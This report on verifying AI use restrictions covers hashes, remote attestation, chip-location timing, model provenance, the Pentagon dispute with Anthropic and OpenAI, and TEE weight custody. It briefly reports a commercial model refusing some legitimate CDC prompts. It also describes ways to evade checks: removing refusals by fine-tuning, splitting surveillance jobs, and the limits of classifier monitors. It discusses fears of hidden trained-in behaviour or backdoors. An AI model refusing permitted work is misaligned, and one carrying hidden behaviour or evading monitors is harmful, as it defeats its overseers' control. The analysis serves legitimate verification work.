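# Deployment attestations and model provenance: checking that restrictions on AI use are kept

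## What has to be checked when AI use is restricted

A deployment attestation is a signed statement of which AI model is running, on what machine, and with what software around it. Provenance is a model's history, including its training, the older models it descends from, the changes people have made to it and the parties that have held it. Both matter because AI models often come with use restrictions, which are rules in a law, contract, licence or treaty on who may use a model, where, with what safeguards or for what purpose. For example, a developer may forbid customers to use its model for mass surveillance, or a government may keep a model out of certain countries. Such rules are harder to check than to write, because the model often runs on someone else's machine or answers requests that the rule's author never sees.

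The developer makes the model, the deployer runs it for users, and the verifier checks what the other two claim. One company can be both developer and deployer, for example when it sells access to its own model over the internet. If the developer hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.

The best-known thresholds in AI law are of little help to a verifier checking restrictions on AI use. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, they apply to the computation used to train a model (10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act) and impose no duties based on the computation used to run it.

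### One licence, four kinds of restriction

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a company that will run it on its own servers. The licence allows version M, with filter F switched on, in country R, and not for surveillance. Each term represents a kind of restriction found in real licences. The first restricts which model the company may run. The second requires a safeguard, here one part of the safety stack, which is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring that run around a model in service. The third restricts where the model may run, and a stricter licence would name the individual machines. The last restricts what the model may be used for.

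A computer can examine M and F because they are files. R is a fact about a building's location. People carry out surveillance using the computer's output, and the computer may hold no record of it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) similarly divides the checks on exported AI chips into where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. That scheme has no counterpart to M and F, because a chip will run whatever model its owner loads.

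### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, so a sentence and a terabyte of weights both produce 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2^128 attempts, so the hash can be used in place of the file.

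*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes how a developer could represent a model's weights with a single hash. For a small model, the developer joins all the weights in a fixed order and hashes the result. For a large one, the developer hashes each layer separately, h_i = SHA-256(W_i), then hashes those hashes together in pairs and repeats the pairing until one value remains. A change in any layer changes this final value, called the Merkle root.

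To sign a text digitally, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. One of Sharif's sample records describes a body of training data and has a field for whether all the data is licensed, set to "true". The signature would be equally valid whether the developer had checked every document or none.

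### Remote attestation, step by step

The developer can now publish the hash of M, but that alone does not get a verifier far. The company could run some other model and send back M's hash, which it has read in the licence. Remote attestation deals with this by having the hardware do the reporting, with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to reach. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, described the general scheme in 2023 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. For the licence it would run like this:

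1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the company's machine.
2. A protected part of the hardware takes measurements, which are hashes of the software and weights on the machine: the startup code, the operating system, the program that serves the model, filter F and the weights.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the random number together, using a private key that sits inside the chip.
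4. The verifier checks the signature with a public key for which the chip's manufacturer vouches, and checks that the random number is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with approved values, and accepts or refuses the machine.

The random number keeps the company from recording one good answer and replaying it. Step 2 happens in stages. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that will start the machine, that program measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can measure applications. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for it, as well as for the signing key. Anyone who compromised either one in the factory could forge every later result.

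Commercial versions of this exist. NVIDIA, which designs many of the chips that AI models run on, offers a Remote Attestation Service for its data-centre hardware. The approved values come in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The developer would have to supply the same kind of approved values for M and F.

The protected part of the hardware is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what it loaded. The isolation is needed because the owner is the company being checked, which has administrator rights on its servers and can physically open them. TEEs have weaknesses of their own. These belong with the question of weight custody, as does the use of attestation to decide whether a machine gets the key to an encrypted model.

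### What a valid result proves

If all five steps succeed, the verifier knows that a chip of a known make signed a set of measurements after the verifier sent its number, and that these measurements match the approved ones. This is good evidence for M and F, and far better than a letter from the company.

The attestation is evidence about only one moment, however. The company could load something else a second later, and Birkholz and colleagues accept that frequent checks only narrow this gap. The random number shows when the hardware signed the hash, not when it measured it, so the hardware may sign a hash today that it took at startup weeks ago. The result also covers only one machine, and the company may have a second copy of M on an ordinary server. Establishing that the checks cover every machine is the problem of completeness, which matters most in agreements between states.

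Filter F's settings also have to be checked. According to Ansari, Google's cloud service for AI models, Vertex AI, lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four categories of harmful content. If the threshold is in a settings file that nobody hashes, F can be running unaltered while blocking almost nothing. The condition "filter F switched on" therefore has to specify the filter's code, its settings, and the program that sends every request through it, and the measurement has to include all three. If a licence names only the filter, people could disagree in good faith about whether the company complied.

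A hash is too strict a check for M. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and changes its behaviour only slightly. The compressed copy has a new hash, but so does a copy of M that someone has trained further to remove its refusals, which Ansari notes researchers have shown is possible. Both copies fail the hash check, so it can't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one. Sharif proposes handling the harmless case with another signed record that ties the compressed copy to the original and lists how much each layer differs, so that an unusual change in one layer stands out.

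Few customers can ask for any of this at present. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none of them offered TEE attestation through its main interface for using models. Google and Amazon do rent out machines with TEEs, and NVIDIA documents the feature for two of its leading chips, so Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari also rates twenty mechanisms, including TEE attestation, and finds none adequate when the deployer is a technically strong state. The ratings are one author's judgement, and a second rater went over only seven of them, but this conclusion seems hard to dispute.

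### Country R

Remote attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS does not solve this problem, because people can fake the signal and it often fails to get through data centre walls.

The method that has drawn the most attention measures delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a landmark server at a known place that sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which carries the chip's authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after a time t is at most c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark, and in practice nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed. The company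 can delay a reply to make the chip look more distant, but it cannot make the reply arrive sooner, so the method can only show that a chip is close to a landmark, never that it is far from one. The landmark also has to be well inside R, so that the circle in which the chip must lie falls within the border set by the licence.

Most of the work on this comes from American export controls on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, telling him in technical discussions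 that of course they could do it, though never in writing. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

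Independent analysts recommend something close to that combination. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges timed signals backed by physical inspections to be the most feasible approach, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. CSET expects the approach to produce leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers, but not to provide proof. Avellar adds that timing gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored, and that a video tour of a data centre, the cheap substitute for a visit, can be faked with synthetic footage.

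To check the licence, the verifier needs to know where a chip is and also needs an attestation from that same chip that it is running M. A cloud provider's region settings cannot replace this evidence, because, as Ansari notes, they record where the provider admitted and routed a request, not which hardware did the computing. The licence is also unclear about whether the company has used M in country R if the servers are in R but the user sending requests is abroad, and timing the chip will not settle that question.

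### Not for surveillance

Suppose the company gives the model ten thousand private messages and asks it to work out who knows whom. The request could come from an investigator with a warrant in a fraud case or from a security service watching a protest movement. In both cases, M would run the same computation in country R with F switched on, and every hash would match. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to know the inputs (whose messages these are and how the company got them), the context (who ordered the work and on what authority), and what happens to the answer.

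The difficulty would remain even with better hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a much more ambitious design than today's TEEs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out and, if its owner or a group of states so decides, enforce rules on it. Petrie and colleagues concede that misuse depends on what people do with a result, which the device cannot detect. In their example, someone who wants to repair security holes in a computer system and someone who wants to exploit them run the same search to find them. The hardware can therefore separate permitted from forbidden use only where the two involve different computations.

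Prohibited uses sometimes look different from permitted ones. A model that takes in live pictures from thousands of cameras around the clock does not look like an office assistant, and F might refuse a plain request to track a named person. This catches careless deployers, but one who expects the check can split the job into innocent-looking pieces or do the incriminating step in other software.

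Other evidence has to come from outside the machine. Petrie and colleagues mention on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work as sources of the missing context. Avellar suggests comparing a customer's declared use with public evidence of its business, such as corporate records. That would expose a shell company with no plausible need for the technology, but it would probably miss a telecoms firm that also does some surveillance.

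A developer that hosts the model itself is better placed to check how it is used, because the prompts and answers pass through its own systems, but what it can see still depends on the contract. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them.

### Declarations, audits and proofs

When nobody can measure something directly, checkers have to rely on a statement about it, and the statement's reliability depends on what backs it. A bare declaration depends on the honesty of whoever makes it. Ansari includes developers' published test reports on their own models in this class, because outsiders can read them but have to trust that they are honest and complete. A declaration backed by audit and liability is more reliable, because someone else may inspect the records and a false statement brings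 financial or more serious penalties. Technical proof, such as a signed measurement or a timed reply, depends least on the speaker's honesty.

According to Newsroom America, the draft Chip Security Act would accept company attestations, facility inspections or location signals from the chips. In the bill, "attestation" means a statement by a company, whereas in remote attestation it means measurements that a chip has signed. A contract that calls for "attestation" without defining it could mean either.

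Technical proof is strong on narrow questions, so the three can't be ranked simply by strength. It is better than an auditor for checking M and F, because an auditor cannot read a terabyte of weights. For the surveillance term, an auditor with access to the logs, contracts and staff will give a more accurate answer than any hash.

### Declared and inferred provenance

The licence also depends on everyone knowing what M is. This is a question of provenance, and there are two kinds of evidence for it.

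Declared provenance consists of records that the people handling a model signed as they worked. Sharif proposes a chain of these records, covering the training data, the weights, any compressed version, each deployment and each output. Every record contains the hash of the previous one, so a verifier can trace an output back to the training data, checking a signature at each step. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 2 October 2026 and has no standing as a standard. The chain also covers only what people choose to record, so someone could copy M's weights, rename them and sign a new first record, and every signature in the resulting chain would be valid.

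Inferred provenance does not need the holder's cooperation. The verifier compares the model's weights or behaviour with those of a suspected ancestor and judges from the similarity whether the model was derived from it. This judgement has some rate of error, whereas a signature check gives a yes or no. But inferred provenance is the only kind of evidence available against someone who has declared nothing, or declared something false.

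### Questions to put to every case

The first things to find out about any real restriction are who claims to be keeping it and who checks that claim. Avellar names three candidates for checking chip exports: the government agency, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by the agency, though no accreditation system exists yet. CSET proposes having a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. If deployers check themselves, the result is still only their own declaration, however good the equipment.

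Deployers can have honest reasons for hiding things from a verifier. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence reveals which software a machine runs, which helps an attacker choose a method. Petrie and colleagues try to address such objections by having the hardware confirm a general claim, for instance that a model's training stayed below some amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. Nobody has an equally neat solution for prompts and answers, which a verifier would most need to see to judge what a model is being used for.

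The methods Avellar describes detect violations, but somebody still has to investigate them and impose a penalty. Petrie and colleagues' chips could go further and stop working unless they received a regular update, every three months in one version. The imaginary licence has no such mechanism. If the company breaks it, the developer can end the contract and sue, but the company will still have the weights.

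## Military use: Claude and OpenAI's models on classified networks

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on how the US military could use them. One, like the surveillance term in the imaginary licence, forbade mass surveillance of Americans. The other forbade lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off, and the same day OpenAI agreed to put its own models on classified networks, under restrictions that OpenAI considers stronger. The technical details of such arrangements are usually secret, but Anthropic sued, and the case made many of them public.

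### What Anthropic could see

The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

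The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that monitors requests and can intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the second layer was much weaker. A monitor gave prompts a risk score and recorded it, but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or their scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems.

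That left the usage policy, which Anthropic had loosened a good deal for the military by January 2026 to allow analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans remained throughout. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If a military unit had broken either ban, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a journalist or a contractor. It once learned of a military use in roughly this way. One of its executives questioned a software vendor about Claude's part in an operation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

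An episode from 2025 shows why a government customer might want a thin middle layer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the episode, though Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

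### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

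The surveillance clause of 28 February ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

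OpenAI backs the wording by pointing to how it will supply the models. They run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update it. Its engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI concludes that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

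Parts of this are fairly easy to check. A company that hosts a model knows whether it has handed over the weights, and it should know which organisations have accounts. Excluding the NSA is therefore more practical than most restrictions, although an analyst elsewhere in the Pentagon could pass results on. Remote attestation could also show an outsider that the classifiers were present. But the red lines concern what people do with the model, and OpenAI relies mainly on its classifiers and staff to see that they are kept.

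### What a classifier can tell

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores a prompt or an answer for some category of content. In OpenAI's cloud, it could have access to the text, attached files, the model's answers, and probably which account sent the request and how often. Suppose an analyst uploads location records, bought from a data broker, for a few thousand phones and asks which ones visited two addresses in the same week. If the coordinates are in Ohio, a decent classifier should detect that. It should also detect an account that asks the same question about fifty thousand people in turn. It therefore has a fair chance of catching large-scale, undisguised surveillance.

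It would do worse with the rest of the clause. A phone's location doesn't reliably show whether its owner is American, since a foreign agent may have a phone in Ohio or an American student one in Berlin. The upload may contain only device numbers, with the names in a database that the model never accesses. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also make the clause depend on the analyst's state of mind, and the best evidence of that is orders, emails and testimony. An analyst who collects Americans' records during a search aimed at foreigners may well be within the contract, but the prompts could look identical if the Americans were the real target.

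OpenAI argues that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one with a working connection, which could send pictures to the cloud and act on the coordinates that come back. The contract forbids using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But a classifier reading the traffic can't verify that an officer approved the target between the model's answer and the shot, so that check would have to rely on someone's report.

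False alarms are also a problem, because ordinary military work looks a lot like what these classifiers are supposed to catch. As an invented example, suppose users send a million prompts a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 alerts a day, nine of them real. A classifier tuned on military traffic might do much better, but somebody would still have to check the context of each alert.

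### Who reads the alerts, and what they can do

OpenAI's announcement does not specify who would read the alerts. Its researchers with security clearances are the most likely readers, but they can see only the classified information that the government decides they need for their work. A researcher who found a violation could not freely describe it to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people with the authority to act on it. If Pentagon staff read the alerts first, the arrangement would be close to the one Anthropic had, with a monitor whose scores the supplier never sees.

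OpenAI says that it could end the contract if the government broke it, "as with any contract", and that it does not expect this to happen. Its control of the safety stack should also let it block individual requests, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But the contract grants use for all lawful purposes, so it is unclear which requests OpenAI may block. If it blocked one that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved, the Pentagon could accuse OpenAI of breaking the contract.

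A supplier may not be free to end the contract either. According to the district court, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or make it supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Any supplier considering ending its contract would have to take the same threats into account. A supplier could sue over a breach, but the evidence would be classified, and the government could ask a judge to exclude it.

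### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public was "just straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since his company had lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI that day. But it had more experience than most of supplying models to classified networks.

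Scientific American criticizes OpenAI for first accepting the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then hastily adding the surveillance limits after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under pressure from staff and the public. Two weeks before the deal, Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. That report is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it keeps a full safety stack on the classified network, but it means the stack there may differ from the one the public knows. An outsider cannot judge that stack without knowing which filters it contains and how they are set.

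OpenAI replies mainly by comparing itself with other developers. It argues that they reduced their safeguards and relied on usage policies, and that its own contract is easier to enforce because it includes live classifiers, cloud-only supply and cleared staff. Lin's findings support this in Anthropic's case. OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published clauses support this only in part. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023, but the general permission refers only to "applicable law", which a court could easily read as the law at the time of use.

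OpenAI's set-up gives it a real chance of detecting careless or blatant violations, whereas Anthropic had almost no chance. "Independently verify" is still too strong a phrase, because much of the information that distinguishes a permitted use from a forbidden one never passes through OpenAI's systems.

### Access as a check and as a threat

To check properly that its red lines are kept, a supplier would need to read the prompts, find out who ordered the work and what came of it, and be able to stop it. For a military customer, this means that a private company learns its secrets and could turn off a system in wartime.

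The Pentagon gave this fear as its official reason for excluding Anthropic. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain back doors. Anthropic answered in court that it had no access to deployed models. Nobody can update Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government had no evidence to the contrary, and the district court found that it had "backed away" from its claim.

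Anthropic won the argument about back doors by showing that it can't reach into the Pentagon's systems to sabotage an operation. The same lack of access made its restrictions impossible to check, because Anthropic can't see whether an operation is lawful or whether it is surveillance.

OpenAI's agreement looks odd beside this. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon agreed to let it run and update software that sits between the military and the model, which is more control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. Most likely, the Pentagon cared less about access than about who decides what is allowed, and OpenAI had conceded that point by accepting "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may also expect that the classifiers will never block anything it wants to do. If one did block something important, OpenAI and the Pentagon would probably have the same dispute that Anthropic had.

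### The Pentagon's argument and the appeals ruling

In a democracy, elected governments decide how to fight wars, within laws that legislatures make and courts interpret. A company that forbids military uses that the law allows takes part of that decision for itself, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

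Because "mass surveillance" is an imprecise term, the Pentagon also has a practical worry that an officer relying on Claude during an operation would have to guess how Anthropic interprets it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Amodei disputes this, and in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) he describes the exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Even so, if only the company can grant an exception to the rule, a commander has reason to worry about having to call for permission.

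The hardest problem to address is that a developer that disapproved of certain missions could train its disapproval into the model before delivery. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Hashes and attestation cannot detect this, because they prove only that the Pentagon is running the model Anthropic delivered. Testing helps, but a hidden behaviour may appear only in circumstances the testers did not think of.

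Lin responded that this is true of every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted, and she found no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. The Pentagon had also accepted the restrictions for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic answers the point about democracy by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address. That is a good reason for Congress to act. The main disagreement is over whether it also entitles a supplier to fill the gap by contract, and technical evidence won't resolve that.

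Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and that the designation did not fit 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute about sabotage by adversaries. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk covered by that law. Judge Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority as finding that weighing the risks of a new technology fell within the Secretary's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's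 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", remarks that would apply equally well to OpenAI's models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed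 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open then, and the September ruling stands unless the full court intervenes. Neither lawsuit was about whether the military had broken Anthropic's terms.

### Getting Claude out

The cut-off created a new restriction, this time barring the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude. Checking compliance means establishing that a particular model has been removed, and perhaps that nothing made with it remains, rather than tracing where a model came from.

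President Trump's order of 27 February gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove them from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the ban into current and future contracts. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force after the appeals court refused in April to pause it, and MeriTalk reported that it kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

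Contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon continued to sell Claude to other customers. Hegseth had originally barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

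A contractor that sends defence data to Claude is plainly using it. It is less clear whether a contractor is using Claude if its engineers wrote part of a radar program with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the delivered program contains no AI. The regulation accompanying section 3252 covers equipment that a contract requires the contractor to use, including use "to a significant extent" in providing a service or product. It excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. On that reading, the regulation would mostly not cover a coding tool that the engineers chose themselves. But the memo of 5 March applied to all defence contracts, and the surviving designation rests on the 2018 law. Several trade associations told the district court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products in which "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic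 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer industry association CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling has added to the uncertainty.

Evidence would be scarce even under a clear rule. Finished code carries no reliable mark of the tool that wrote it. A contractor can search its own bills, accounts and programming logs, but a subcontractor two levels down may have kept none. The certificate is a declaration backed by the penalties for lying to the government, and its signer may not know whether it is true. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products altogether. This is drastic, but it is probably the simplest way to make a certificate safe to sign. Federal purchasing clauses that require declarations of a model's origin have a similar problem.

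The Pentagon's dependence on Claude made it hard to remove. A defence official told Axios that disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass" (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software for the military. According to Fine Day Radio's *Military Resists Pentagon Order to Drop Popular AI Tool Despite Security Concerns*, Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools, and some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work on large datasets that Claude used to do. Some parts of the military acted early. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

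Claude was still in use when the deadline passed. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearly complete in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre carried the BBC's Spanish-language version, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which says that the military had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence and had to move to other models. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the same BBC report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them.

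Yet the Russian-language site hronika.info, also drawing on the BBC, reported in *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* ("Anthropic blacklisted, but still at its post", 2026) that Claude had been used to analyse data as recently as the week before, according to the BBC's sources, who included former military staff and contractors. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later told the American broadcaster CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (14 October 2026).

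All of these accounts can be true if the switch came around the end of September. But those vouching for the switch are the department, which had missed its own deadline, and the contractor whose system was in question, and most of the people who describe late use are anonymous. Maven's records of its calls to each model would show when it last sent a request to Claude. Proving that no copy of Claude remains is much harder. Investigators would have to search every machine, including backups and disconnected networks, for files whose hashes match Claude's weights, and the search would cover only the machines they had listed.

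### Evidence the Pentagon itself holds

The best records for checking either company's red lines are on the Pentagon's side. For example, Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's risk scores, but presumably someone in the government or at a contractor could. An inspector with access might take the highest-scoring prompts, look up the order behind each one, and ask what happened to the answer. For surveillance, the inspector could compare the people named in the data with the legal approvals for collecting it. For weapons, the record of who approved each strike, and when, would show whether a person made the decision. An approval two seconds after the model's recommendation would suggest that the approver gave it little thought. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need similar records, but there is no inspector whom both sides already trust.

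The inspector should also draw prompts at random to find violations the monitor missed. If n random prompts contain no violation, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean prompts put it under about 1%. A sample of that size would expose widespread abuse, but if only ten prompts in a million were violations, the inspector would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding one. The monitor's alerts or a whistleblower are more likely to reveal such rare violations.

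All of this depends on complete logs, which are kept by the organisation under inspection. As a partial safeguard, it could chain the entries by hash, like the records in Sharif's proposal, and send the newest hash to the supplier every day. The hash reveals nothing about the prompts, but an inspector could use it to detect later deletions or changes. It would not expose work that was never logged. The supplier could also receive a short unclassified summary of how many cases the inspector reviewed and how many broke the terms. This would give the supplier much more assurance than a promise, without placing it in the chain of command.

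The Pentagon's inspector general is the obvious choice to inspect compliance. The office audits the department from within, reports to both Congress and the Secretary, and has staff with the necessary clearances. But its independence is weakest where these restrictions apply, because US law lets the Secretary stop an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters if he judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then be notified, but it would not learn what the audit would have found.

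## Weight custody: releasing a model only to approved machines

Once Claude Gov was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not switch it off. The developer in the imaginary licence has the same problem, because a company that breaks the terms still has a working copy of M. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format that addresses this problem. The developer hands over encrypted weights, and a machine receives the key only after it proves that it is running approved software.

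Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, attributes the demand to customers who want the most valuable models but insist on running them on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's legal borders. Most earlier uses of TEEs for AI, which the industry calls confidential computing, hide the customer's data from the supplier. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says WCM does the reverse, protecting "the model from the customer".

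### How the key reaches the machine

Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Applied to the licence for M, it would go like this:

1. The developer encrypts M and writes a manifest, which contains the identity of the weights and the conditions for releasing the key. The conditions list the measurements of the approved serving program and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The developer signs the manifest, and so does the custodian, the party that will run the key service.
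2. The company copies the encrypted weights and the manifest to its own servers. It could copy them anywhere else too, but they are useless without the key.
3. The company starts the serving program inside a TEE. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for a random number that works only once.
4. The hardware signs its measurements together with that number and the program's public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's computing, supplies signed evidence of its own.
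5. The key service checks the signatures, the random number and the measurements, and whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them. If everything is in order, it encrypts M's key with the program's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts M in protected memory and starts answering requests. Its permission lasts for a set period. If the key service does not renew it, the program has to stop and erase the key.

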